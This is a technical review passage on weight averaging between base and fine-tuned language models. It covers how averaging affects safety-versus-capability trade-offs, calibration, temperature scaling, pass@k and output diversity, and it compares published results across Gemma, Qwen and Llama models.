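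In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also intervene during training, and they report a better overall balance between safety and general ability than they got from weight merging, LoRA or replay. Their method uses gradients on a small set of general examples to estimate which directions in weight space matter for general skills, then removes the part of each safety update that lies along those directions. If an update is (3, 4) and the first coordinate matters for general skills, the method changes it to (0, 4). Averaging at λ = 0.5 would give (1.5, 2), which halves both the harmful and the useful parts of the change.

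This gives projection a clear advantage in principle. It raised the average benchmark gain from 19.7% with ordinary SFT and DPO to 33.0% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But it works only if each step is small and the chosen examples represent the skills that matter, and it can't repair a model that someone else has already trained. Averaging remains the simpler option for a finished model.

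Hu and colleagues also found gains in Gemma and Qwen models, where some mixtures were more accurate on MMLU-Pro than both the base and the tuned version. Averaging had almost no effect in a much smaller model. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes a model with 135 million parameters whose average score on six benchmarks fell only from 0.4141 to 0.4137 after SFT, which left averaging almost nothing to recover. The best of four mixtures scored 0.4150, and another scored 0.4133, lower than both of the models it combined. The paper states that the difference is too small to establish a general benefit.

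### Language skills in vision-language models

Teaching a language model to interpret images can weaken its text skills, much as RLHF can. LLaVA models combine a language model with CLIP's image encoder. *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues, 2025) compared three of them with their original language models on eight text-only tasks. The version built on Mistral did worse than Mistral on every task except CommonsenseQA. The two versions built on Vicuna, a weaker language model, mostly kept their skills, but all three models got worse at school math problems.

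To repair the Mistral version, the team took out its language model, merged it with the original Mistral and reattached the image encoder. They used TIES, which with only one tuned model reduces to keeping the largest weight differences and scaling them. (The formula in the paper adds the difference between the vision model and the original, which would move the weights further away from Mistral. The description of the results makes clear that the merge moved them towards it.)

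Giving the original model a weight of just 0.1 (λ = 0.9) recovered most of the lost language skill and improved three of the five visual tasks. Ratzlaff and colleagues suggest that questions about images require reasoning in language as well as perception, so repairing language skill can help with visual tasks. Larger weights brought the text scores closer to the original Mistral's but made the visual scores worse. The best mixture was therefore much closer to the tuned model than the one Lin and colleagues recommend, possibly because the original Mistral had never learned to use images, while Lin and colleagues' SFT model could already follow instructions.

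### When the scores improve but the text gets worse

Most of these results come from benchmarks with short answers or from automatic judges, which can miss serious faults in longer text. *The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* tests sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and finds that merging for alignment can cause text degeneration, in which a model's writing breaks down, even when overall performance seems to improve. The experiments used task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES, and covered both interpolation and extrapolation beyond the tuned model. With a single tuned model and its base, task arithmetic is equivalent to linear averaging, so linear averaging isn't necessarily safe. A merged model that has regained its reading and translation scores could still produce poor long text, and the quickest way to check is to read some of its longer answers.

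## Recovering calibration

Lin and colleagues measured skills but not calibration, and the earliest checkpoint in their mixtures was an SFT model. Hu and colleagues measured both skills and calibration in mixtures of tuned models and their bases. They used the official releases of Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 7 billion) and Llama-3.1-8B, and varied λ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Most of the figures below come from their SLERP mixtures.

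They measured accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH. Non-experts find GPQA's science questions extremely hard even with web access. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) contains 23 tasks, such as logical deduction, on which earlier models did worse than the average human rater. The prompt included five solved examples for MMLU-Pro, three for BBH and none for GPQA.

### How tuning inflates confidence

Every tuned model with full results was worse calibrated than its base on all three tests. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.06 to 0.45, and Gemma-3-12B's rose to 0.53. Accuracy changed much less, by about 3 points at most in the Gemma and Qwen models, and fell in some of them.

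Hu and colleagues trace the loss of calibration to confidence inflation, a rise in confidence with no matching rise in accuracy. In the three larger Gemma models, mean confidence on GPQA went from around 40% before tuning to over 90% after it. Accuracy hardly moved, falling from 34.7% to 33.6% in the 12-billion-parameter model and rising from 35.0% to 36.2% in the largest.

The published ECE values agree with this. If a model is overconfident in every confidence group, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. The tuned Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.336 and an ECE of 0.597 on GPQA, which implies a mean confidence of 0.933. By the same calculation, the tuned Gemma-3-27B had a mean confidence of about 0.96 on MMLU-Pro, where its accuracy was 0.48. Confidence that high on nearly every question is of little use for deciding which answers to check.

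### What the mixtures recovered

Gemma-3-27B gave these results on MMLU-Pro:

| λ | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 49.4 | 0.037 |
| 0.5 | 51.9 | 0.219 |
| 0.8 | 50.6 | 0.312 |
| 1 (tuned) | 47.8 | 0.478 |

The equal mixture was more accurate than either original model, and its ECE was less than half the tuned model's. Most of the drop in ECE came from lower confidence. Mean confidence, estimated as before, fell from about 96% to about 74%, while the 4-point gain in accuracy accounts for only about a sixth of the drop.

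The recovery is partial. A model that is 74% confident on average but right 52% of the time is still badly overconfident, and its ECE is about six times that of the base model. However, the mixtures were better calibrated than linear interpolation between the two models' ECE values would predict. At λ = 0.8, interpolation gives an ECE of 0.390, while the mixture's was 0.312.

Mixing in a small share of the base model's weights restores much more calibration in some model families than in others. The next table gives ECE on MMLU-Pro for the seven pairs with full results.

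| Model | Tuned (λ = 1) | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.5 | Base (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.642 | 0.527 | 0.272 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.533 | 0.430 | 0.265 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.478 | 0.341 | 0.219 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.326 | 0.172 | 0.113 | 0.055 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.469 | 0.267 | 0.122 | 0.044 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.451 | 0.277 | 0.148 | 0.063 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.191 | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.059 |

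A one-tenth share of the base model undid 19% to 31% of the damage to calibration in the Gemma models, 45% to 57% in the Qwen models and 96% in Llama. Llama recovered almost as much on GPQA, where the same share cut ECE from 0.320 to 0.080 and raised accuracy from 29.1% to 32.4%.

The Llama result looks favorable, but its ECE changes in an odd way. ECE on GPQA stayed between 0.059 and 0.080 across all nine Llama mixtures, then quadrupled between λ = 0.9 and the tuned model. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a similar jump on MMLU-Pro, where its ECE rose by no more than 0.02 at each step up to λ = 0.9 and by 0.154 in the last one. Its score on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, also rose from 10% to 22% in that step.

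The network's behaviour may change that abruptly close to the tuned weights. Or the released tuned models and the mixtures may have been tested slightly differently, for example with chat formatting around the questions in only one case. Testing a mixture built at λ = 1 would distinguish these explanations, since it should match the released model exactly, but Hu and colleagues don't report one.

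The Gemma results give less cause for concern. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell steadily as λ increased, from 41.4% at λ = 0.9 to 39.8% at λ = 1 (the tuned model) and 38.4% at λ = 1.1. These figures are therefore the safer guide to the effect of averaging in the base model at 10% weight.

### What grows with model size

Hu and colleagues report that, as models get larger, averaging improves accuracy more, the choice of λ matters less, and the best λ becomes more predictable.

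In Gemma, the best mixture beat the tuned model on MMLU-Pro by 0.8 points at 4 billion parameters, 4.4 at 12 billion and 4.1 at 27 billion. The gains were larger in the two bigger models partly because their tuned versions scored below their bases. Compared with whichever of the base and tuned models scored higher, the mixture's gain rose steadily but less, from 0.8 to 1.9 to 2.5 points. In Qwen, the gains on this second measure were 0.6, 5.0 and 2.3 points, with the largest in the middle-sized model.

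The second claim holds up well on MMLU-Pro. At all nine values of λ tested, the Gemma-3-27B mixture was more accurate than both original models. But with Gemma-3-4B, mixtures at λ = 0.7 and above were less accurate than the tuned model.

The third claim is weaker. Hu and colleagues say that the best λ for accuracy settles at around 0.4 to 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and GPQA as models grow. The three Gemma models fit this on MMLU-Pro, where their best values were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, from smallest model to largest. But their best values on GPQA were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the Qwen models did best on MMLU-Pro with λ between 0.7 and 0.9.

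Calibration recovery differed between model families but didn't grow with model size. An equal mixture undid 60%, 53% and 59% of the damage on MMLU-Pro in the three Gemma models, and 79%, 82% and 78% in the three Qwen models. Larger models also didn't reliably lose less calibration during tuning. The ECE of the tuned models fell with size in Gemma, from 0.66 at 1 billion parameters to 0.48 at 27 billion, but in Qwen it was lowest in the smallest model.

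### What "better than both parents" covers

Hu and colleagues' main claim is that some mixtures are more accurate than both of the models they combine and better calibrated than the tuned one. Across seven pairs of models and three tests, at least one SLERP mixture was more accurate than both models in the pair in 18 of 21 cases. One exception, Llama on MMLU-Pro, was a tie. The other two were Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B on BBH, where no mixture beat the tuned model under any of the three merging rules.

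Some of these wins are probably luck, because the comparison picks the best of nine mixtures using the same questions it scores them on. GPQA has only a few hundred distinct questions, so the sampling error in a single score is around 2 points, and none of the seven wins on GPQA was larger than that. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions and a sampling error of less than half a point, so gains of 2 points or more there are hard to attribute to chance.

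Mixtures were almost always less well calibrated than their base models, as measured by expected calibration error (ECE). The few that beat both the base and fine-tuned models on both accuracy and ECE did so by very small margins. Anyone who needs only well-calibrated answers to multiple-choice questions is usually better off with the base model.

#### How the tests scored answers

A tester can score a multiple-choice question by taking the option the model gives the highest probability, or by letting the model write a response, with or without reasoning, and extracting the answer from the text. The choice can greatly affect the results. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares several implementations of the MMLU exam and finds that they give widely different scores and even rank models differently.

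Hu and colleagues followed the prompting of a later version of that leaderboard. They don't say whether the models wrote out reasoning on the three tests or whether the questions had chat formatting. A comment in *Resource*, a Hugging Face discussion of the leaderboard's benchmarks, lists MMLU-Pro among its multiple-choice tasks, which suggests the first way of scoring. Measuring ECE also requires a probability for each answer, which option probabilities provide directly.

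Google's own figures point the same way. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* gives MMLU-Pro scores for the same models:

| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro (%) | Base, Hu and colleagues | Base, Google | Tuned, Hu and colleagues | Tuned, Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.2 | 29.8 | 43.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 45.3 | 39.8 | 60.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 52.2 | 47.8 | 67.5 |

Hu and colleagues' scores for the base models are within 3 points of Google's, but the scores for the tuned models differ by 14 to 21 points. The gap also appears on BBH, where the tuned 27-billion-parameter model scored 67.2% in Hu and colleagues' tests and 87.6% in Google's. Google got similarly high scores when it retested Gemma-3-4B for a later paper, *T5Gemma 2* (2025), which reports 40.9% on MMLU-Pro and 71.7% on BBH.

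The most likely explanation is that Google let the tuned models write out their reasoning before answering. The model generates a response in every test setting that Google's report lists for tuned models. Google's base models also wrote out their reasoning on MMLU-Pro, but gained little from it. Tuning taught Gemma to reason its way to an answer, and a test that reads the option probabilities before the model writes anything doesn't measure that skill. A tuned model would also be at a disadvantage without chat formatting, and the published details aren't enough to separate the two effects.

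The difference between Hu and colleagues' tests and Google's affects how to interpret the accuracy gain. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the tuned Gemma-3-27B scores 1.6 points below its base, and an equal mixture of the two scores higher than either, at 51.9%. In Google's tests, the tuned model scores 67.5%, 15 points above its base. Nobody has reported the mixture's accuracy under Google's conditions.

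On MATH Level 5, where the models had to produce the answers themselves, Gemma-3-27B solved 63.1% of the problems after tuning and 52.6% as an equal mixture of the base and tuned models. The scores fell from 55.8% to 43.0% for Gemma-3-12B and from 49.0% to 28.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. No SLERP mixture of any pair beat its tuned parent on these problems, and only one matched it. The mixtures also got worse at following explicit instructions as the base model's share rose.

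Averaging may also fail to recover calibration when a model reasons step by step in writing. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were not well calibrated in that setting, so averaging in the weights of such a model would restore little.

The results apply directly when a program reads a model's probabilities for a list of options, as in sorting messages or forecasting which of several outcomes will happen. For these tasks, a large Gemma model made by averaging the base and tuned weights equally can be more accurate and much less overconfident than the tuned version.

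### Temperature scaling

A much older remedy for overconfidence leaves the weights alone. Temperature scaling divides a model's scores z by a single number T before converting them to probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. If a model gives option A 95% and option B 5%, T = 2 changes these to 81% and 19%, and T = 3 changes them to 73% and 27%. To choose T, a developer finds the value that makes the probabilities best fit the known answers to a few hundred questions.

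Averaging weights can have exactly the same effect as temperature scaling. Suppose it acts like averaging scores, as in the Taylor argument. If the base model has no preference between A and B, mixing at λ multiplies the tuned model's score difference by λ, just as temperature scaling does with T = 1/λ, so λ = 0.5 also turns 95% into 81%. The methods differ when the base model does have a preference. If the tuned model gives A 60% and the base model gives B 80%, an equal mixture gives B 62%, whereas temperature scaling would still favor A at any T.

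Hu and colleagues make three objections to temperature scaling:

1. It never changes which answer comes first, so it can improve ECE but not accuracy.
2. It needs a labelled set of questions for each task, while averaging needs none.
3. It adjusts confidence scores and can't improve the quality of open-ended writing. (They found that mixtures could also restore some variety to written answers.)

The first objection is correct, though it matters less if accuracy improves only when models answer without reasoning. The second is half right. A developer can build an equal mixture without labelled data, but can't tell how well calibrated it is, or whether another λ would be better, without testing it on questions with known answers, and a few hundred of those are enough to fit T. Averaging still has the advantage that a single mixture serves every task, whereas a T chosen for law questions may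 be wrong for chemistry. The third objection holds when temperature scaling is used to correct confidence in finished answers, which is how people normally use it for calibration.

Temperature scaling may well lower ECE further than weight averaging does. An equal mixture of the base and tuned Gemma-3-27B weights still had an ECE of 0.219 on MMLU-Pro. With labelled questions, a developer could raise the tuned model's temperature until its mean confidence fell from 96% to 48%, which was its accuracy. That would remove the overall excess of confidence and leave only errors that cancel out between groups, such as too much confidence on hard questions and too little on easy ones. Hu and colleagues don't report results for temperature scaling, so their paper can't show which method lowers ECE more.

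### EpiCaR and a direct comparison

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) provide such a comparison in *EPICAR*, although it isn't their main purpose. They propose a way of training models to reason without making them overconfident, and test it against both averaging and temperature scaling.

EpiCaR (short for "epistemically-calibrated reasoning") builds on STaR ("self-taught reasoner"), a method in which a model writes several solutions to each problem in a training set and then trains on those that reached the right answer. The process then repeats with the improved model. Because the model trains only on successes, it never learns what a failed solution looks like. EpiCaR keeps the failures and uses them in a second task, where the model judges whether each solution is correct. It trains on "yes" for right solutions and "no" for wrong ones. Both tasks use the ordinary next-token objective.

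The model's confidence is then its own rating of its finished solution:

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Hu and colleagues' experiments instead measure confidence without asking the model to assess itself. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, its confidence is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75.

During training, the automatic checker can reject a correct solution if the model doesn't mark its final answer in the expected format, and the model would then learn to rate good reasoning as bad. The team prevented this by forcing the expected format whenever the model was about to stop without it. Without this step, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B after training fell from 14.5% to 2.6%.

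The team trained three Llama models and three Qwen models for three rounds on MATH, a set of competition problems. For the averaging baseline, they mixed each STaR model with the model it started from, varying the mixing weight λ in steps of 0.2, and reported the λ they judged best for accuracy and calibration together. The table gives ECE on MATH.

| Model | Before training | STaR | STaR with averaging | STaR with temperature scaling | EpiCaR |
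|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.838 | 0.515 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.377 | 0.344 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.492 | 0.381 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.111 | 0.102 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.240 | 0.154 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.190 | 0.117 | 0.131 |

Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than averaging for all six models. The team fitted T on 500 labelled problems and measured ECE on the rest, a setup in which temperature scaling should do well. Compared with temperature scaling alone, averaging first and then scaling lowered ECE for two models, raised it for two and made no difference for the other two.

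ECE stayed high in the Llama models even after scaling. Scaling moves a yes-or-no rating towards 50% but never past it. If a model is right 13% of the time and always leans towards "yes", no value of T can bring its ECE below about 0.37, and Llama-3-8B ended up at 0.381. This limit doesn't apply to a ten-option exam, where scaling can lower confidence to 10%.

EpiCaR had a lower ECE than averaging for four of the six models, by a wide margin for Llama-3-3B (0.108 compared with 0.377). It had a higher ECE for the smallest model in each family. Llama-3-1B solved only about 3% of the problems, so it had few correct solutions to learn from. EpiCaR was also more accurate than averaging for every model except Llama-3-1B (for example, 49.8% compared with 48.1% for Qwen-3-8B).

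This was a hard test for averaging, though, because in most cases there was almost no lost calibration to recover. The Llama models were badly calibrated before STaR, which changed their ECE by less than 0.01, so averaging the weights from before and after couldn't be expected to help. Yeom and colleagues trained with LoRA on a single kind of problem, which is far milder than the full post-training behind Gemma or Qwen2.5.

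Only Qwen-3-4B suffered a large loss from STaR, and there averaging worked as a dial much as it did for Hu and colleagues:

| λ | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.7 | 0.093 |
| 0.2 | 41.8 | 0.102 |
| 0.4 | 41.6 | 0.143 |
| 0.6 | 42.3 | 0.191 |
| 0.8 | 42.6 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 43.2 | 0.273 |

The main comparison used λ = 0.8, which favours accuracy. At λ = 0.2, averaging had a lower ECE than EpiCaR's 0.137 but lost 1.7 points of accuracy. EpiCaR, with an accuracy of 43.5%, still offers the better combination of accuracy and calibration for this model, but the calibration gap comes partly from the choice of λ. No mixture was more accurate than the STaR model, in line with the MATH results for Gemma and Qwen2.5.

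Calibration gained through training may not transfer to new kinds of problems. On the school math problems of GSM8K, which weren't in the training data, EpiCaR had a higher ECE than STaR for four of the six models. For Qwen-3-8B, the ECE was 0.364 with EpiCaR and 0.215 with STaR. In all six models, however, the confidence ratings became better at ranking correct solutions above wrong ones. A developer with some labelled problems of the new kind could correct the overall level of confidence with temperature scaling, which leaves the ranking intact. Yeom and colleagues didn't test averaging on GSM8K.

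Their experiments also bear on a fourth option, self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question many times and the share of answers that agree serves as the confidence. With 30 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems, this gave the STaR models an ECE of 0.053 for Llama-3-8B and 0.101 for Qwen-3-8B, well below the ECE from the models' own ratings. Hu and colleagues dismiss self-consistency because they expect an overconfident model to repeat the same wrong answer. The STaR models didn't do this, though models with heavier post-training may. Sampling 30 answers also takes 30 times as much compute as sampling one.

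Developers can combine averaging with training for calibration. Yeom and colleagues also mixed their EpiCaR models with the originals, and this helped most where the training had gone wrong. For Qwen-3-1.7B, a mixture at λ = 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.297 to 0.161 and raised accuracy slightly, from 42.3% to 43.1%.

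## Recovering varied output and the ability to predict groups of people

Tuning can harm two different abilities, giving varied answers and predicting how groups of people will respond. Someone who asks a model for ten café names wants ten different good ones, and doesn't care how often the model would have given each. But to predict how a country would vote on a new tax, the model's probabilities need to match the real split, say 60% to 40%. A model that picked "yes" or "no" with equal probability would be as varied as possible and still wrong about the voters. There is much more evidence on whether averaging restores varied answers than on whether it restores accurate predictions about people.

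### What repeated attempts can gain

For problems with a checkable answer, the usual measure of useful variety is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability ρ, all k of them fail with probability (1 − ρ)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

Suppose model A solves each of two problems half the time, while model B always solves the first and never solves the second. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. Given four attempts, A solves each problem with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. B's pass@4 is still 0.5, because it fails the second problem every time.

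Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, build a general account on this difference. Over a whole test set, the average chance of failing twice is the mean of (1 − ρ)², which equals the square of the mean error rate plus the variance of ρ. For more than two attempts, the same two quantities set a ceiling:

average pass@k ≤ 1 − (bias² + variance)^(k/2)

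"Bias" here means the mean error rate, and "variance" means how much ρ differs from problem to problem. (In the earlier formula for weight averages, variance meant the scatter between training runs.) A and B both have a bias of 0.5, but A's variance is 0 and B's is 0.25. At k = 2 the formula gives the exact pass@k, which is 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B. At k = 4 it gives a ceiling of 0.94 for A, which A reaches, and 0.75 for B, which scores only 0.5. Reducing bias or variance always raises the ceiling, but it guarantees a higher pass@k only when k = 2.

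A model resembles B when it almost always gives the same answer to a given problem. Its ρ is then near 1 on problems where that answer is right and near 0 where it's wrong. Some of the variance in ρ also comes from differences in difficulty between problems, which more varied sampling can't remove.

### Averaging two checkpoints from one SFT run

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 30,000 reworded questions from GSM8K and MATH. They then sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. Pass@1 rose throughout training, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. By the end, Gemma put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning for each GSM8K problem. It produced fewer distinct final answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic steps.

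Their remedy was a form of WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues had tested on image classifiers. They averaged the weights of the latest checkpoint and one from the end of the first epoch in equal proportion (λ = 0.5). The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and had a higher pass@1 than the latest checkpoint. With averaging, both measures kept improving as SFT went on, so longer training no longer reduced variety.

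The earlier model in this average is not the base model, so the average can recover only the variety that the later epochs removed. That may exclude much of what was lost, since *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that variety collapsed early in Qwen3-8B's fine-tuning on games. Averaging with the base model has its own drawback, though, as Wu and colleagues' Qwen3 mixtures showed.

Pass@k requires a way to recognize a right answer. Without an answer key, a developer has to choose among the attempts by majority vote or with a reward model. With these methods, the averaged Gemma model did 5–7% better than the final SFT checkpoint on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and its lead grew with the number of attempts.

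Dang and colleagues also trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of mathematics, science and coding questions with worked solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They tested it on AIME24, a mathematics competition whose problems are unlike the training data. Here pass@k never fell, though its growth slowed. Averaging the final checkpoint with the one from the third epoch improved both pass@1 and pass@k. This evidence is weaker because AIME24 has only 30 problems. Both checkpoints also descend from a model that Alibaba had already tuned, so the average couldn't restore anything lost in that earlier tuning.

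#### A better start for reinforcement learning

The averaged models also gained more from further training. The team then trained the models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method in which the model writes several answers to each question and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. The reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Starting from the averaged weights gave a higher pass@1 with less data than starting from the last SFT checkpoint. It also beat starting from the earlier checkpoint that had the best pass@4.

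The way GRPO scores answers may explain this. It compares each answer's reward with the group average, so the model learns nothing from a question when every answer earns the same reward. With eight answers per question, this happens less than 1% of the time at a success rate of 0.5, 85% of the time at 0.98, and always at 0. A model like B therefore learns nothing from most of its training questions.

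### Why a higher sampling temperature doesn't do the same

Raising the temperature, which the previous section used to correct confidence, also makes a model's writing more varied when the developer applies it to every token, so it is an alternative to averaging. On GSM8K, the team sampled from Gemma-2-2B at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6 throughout SFT. Higher temperatures raised pass@k, but no SFT checkpoint at any of these temperatures reached the pass@k of the final averaged model.

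Sampling at a temperature of 1.5 reduced variance by making success rates more even across problems, but it increased bias by raising the mean error rate. Averaging the weights reduced both bias and variance. This is probably because a higher temperature makes every choice in a solution more random, including those with only one right option. Suppose a solution contains 50 tokens where the model must choose between two options, and it picks the right one with probability 0.99 each time. The probability that it picks correctly all 50 times is 0.61. At T = 1.5, the probability of each correct choice falls to 0.955, and the probability of making all 50 correctly falls to 0.10. *SED-SFT* (2026) similarly argues that training should preserve variety only at tokens where the reasoning could branch, and that preserving it elsewhere may reduce accuracy.

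Min-p sampling is meant to avoid this problem by discarding very unlikely tokens before drawing one. But at a temperature of 1.6, no min-p setting matched the best pass@1 at a temperature of 1.

Random sampling also wastes attempts by repeating guesses. Dang and colleagues compared it with an ideal strategy that ranks a model's final answers by their total probability and submits each of the top k once. Across the SFT checkpoints of one small model, the best ordinary sampling reached a pass@4 of about 0.67, while the ideal strategy reached 0.83. (The main text attributes these figures to Gemma and the appendix to Qwen.) Ranking the answers requires many extra samples, but the result shows that a model may be capable of more variety than its samples show.

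### How training removes variety

Part of the cause is the same confidence inflation that harms calibration. Dang and colleagues illustrate it with a linear classifier, which multiplies an input by a list of weights and converts the score into a probability. Once the classifier gets every training example right, further training can still lower the loss by making all the weights larger, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1.

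Suppose two test problems have scores of 1 and −0.5, which translate into success rates of 0.73 and 0.38. If further training multiplies the weights by four, the rates become 0.98 and 0.12. Pass@1, averaged over the two problems, is 0.55 both before and after, but pass@4 falls from 0.92 to 0.70. Sampling at a temperature of 4 would exactly reverse this drop in this simple model. It doesn't do so in a language model, which suggests that SFT changes more than the overall scale of the scores.

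The loss of variety also depends on the training data. *SED-SFT* points out that cross-entropy drives a model towards the one solution it sees for each question, even when others would be just as good. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that, over 15 tasks, output was on average 62% less varied than the base model's after SFT for long reasoning, and 38% less varied after SFT for direct answers. The paper attributes the larger loss to the reasoning examples, which came from only two teacher models. The direct-answer model started from the reasoning model, and SFT on data from many sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, so more training can make a model's output more varied again if the examples are varied enough.

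Reinforcement learning seems less likely to do this. Dang and colleagues studied a simplified setting with several equally good actions, each earning a reward of 1, and one bad action earning 0. They proved two results:

- **Without a KL penalty, variety disappears.** GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement-learning method, end up choosing a single good action if their steps are small enough. Whichever good action the policy happens to try becomes more likely, so the policy tries it more often and strengthens it again.
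- **With a KL penalty, variety doesn't increase.** If REINFORCE settles on a final policy, the good actions keep their original proportions. A policy that starts with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 on two good actions still prefers the first by three to one at the end.

The exact RLHF solution from the first section leads to the same conclusion about the penalty, because it multiplies the probabilities of answers with equal rewards by the same factor. A language model is much more complicated than a short list of independent actions, and what it learns on one problem can change its answers to another. Still, the result is a reason to restore variety before reinforcement learning rather than count on it returning.

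Some of the loss is harmless, because a model that learns to avoid bad answers has to become less varied. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* separates this necessary loss from the rest by calculating the most variety possible at each level of accuracy. Suppose a game offers ten moves, four of them good, and a model picks a good one 80% of the time. Its choices are most varied if it picks each good move 20% of the time and each bad one about 3%. A model that picks one good move 77% of the time and the other three 1% each is equally accurate but far more repetitive. In the games tested, standard SFT reduced variety more than the gain in accuracy required.

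### Open-ended requests

Unlike a math problem, a request for a story has no right answer, so a test has to measure quality and variety separately. *NoveltyBench* (2025) consists of requests that many different answers could satisfy. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the example of asking the model to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. The standard procedure is to take ten answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1, according to *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025).

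*String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes the benchmark's two measures. "Distinct" is the number of different answers, where answers that a trained classifier judges to be essentially the same count as one. "Utility" is the sum of the quality scores of the answers that aren't repeats, weighted by position. The weights assume that a user has an 80% chance of asking for another answer after each one, so the second answer counts 0.8 as much as the first and the tenth only 0.13 as much.

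Hu and colleagues ran the 100 hand-picked prompts on mixtures of the base and tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B. The tuned model repeated itself, while the base model's answers were varied but unfocused. Some of the mixtures combined high utility with high variety. In their plot, the number of distinct answers out of ten ranges from about two to nine across the models, and utility from about 0.9 to 1.7.

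A mixture can have higher utility than the tuned model it was made from even when its individual answers are worse. For example, ten different answers with a quality of 3 score a total of 13.4 before any rescaling, while one answer with a quality of 10, repeated ten times, scores 10. This tradeoff may suit a user who wants ideas to choose from, but it's bad for a user who reads only the first answer.

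#### Poems, stories and jokes

The most direct test of averaging on creative writing comes from Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and sampled 32 responses to each of 300 prompts for poems, stories and jokes. Another language model scored the quality, and the average difference in meaning between responses served as the measure of variety. They compared weight averaging with their own method, which puts one continuous block of the tuned model's layers back to its base weights. This amounts to setting λ to 0 in those layers and 1 in all the others. Averaged over the models and tasks, the changes from the tuned model were:

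| Method | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging all weights | +27.3% | −6.0% |
| Restoring a block of layers | +42.5% | −2.1% |

Averaging made the writing more varied but noticeably worse, and restoring selected layers did better on both variety and quality. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to averaging. To choose λ and the layers, Zhang and colleagues asked each model for random digits and letters, and looked for settings where the model spread its choices evenly while still following the instructions. This gave a λ of 0.15 for Llama and 0.1 for Gemma, so those two averages were mostly base model. A λ chosen on actual poems might have done better. But Qwen's λ was 0.5, and its poems and stories lost the most quality, so the choice of λ can't explain the whole gap.

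The same models also answered open questions, such as a request to name a US national park. Restoring layers raised the share of possible correct answers that a model gave at least once by 169.5% on average, and lowered precision by 1.8%. Averaging brought only modest gains. On GSM8K, averaging also raised pass@k by less than restoring layers did. However, Zhang and colleagues used only problems that the tuned model had failed when it always chose the most likely token, and almost any change to the model should help on such problems.

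The useful blocks of restored layers began in the middle of the network. Restoring the same number of layers at the start changed little, and restoring them at the end could damage the answers, especially in Qwen.

Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026), in *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, instead join the lower layers of a tuned model to the upper layers of its base and vary the point where the two meet. For Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models with about 7 billion parameters, the outputs of almost every joined model varied more in meaning than the tuned model's. On translation and summarization, the joined models mostly gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than changing the sampling temperature did. The exception was variety of meaning in Qwen, where they only matched the base model sampled at different temperatures.

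That result doesn't necessarily carry over to stories. Sumita and colleagues measured the variety of stories and dialogue but not their quality. They also gave the tuned models plain text without chat formatting, which probably explains why the tuned Qwen translated and summarized worse than its base. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tried a different λ for each layer, which would be a gentler option between the two methods. Lin and colleagues' HMA does this for blocks of layers, but with values chosen to raise reward rather than variety.

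#### Switching models in mid-sentence

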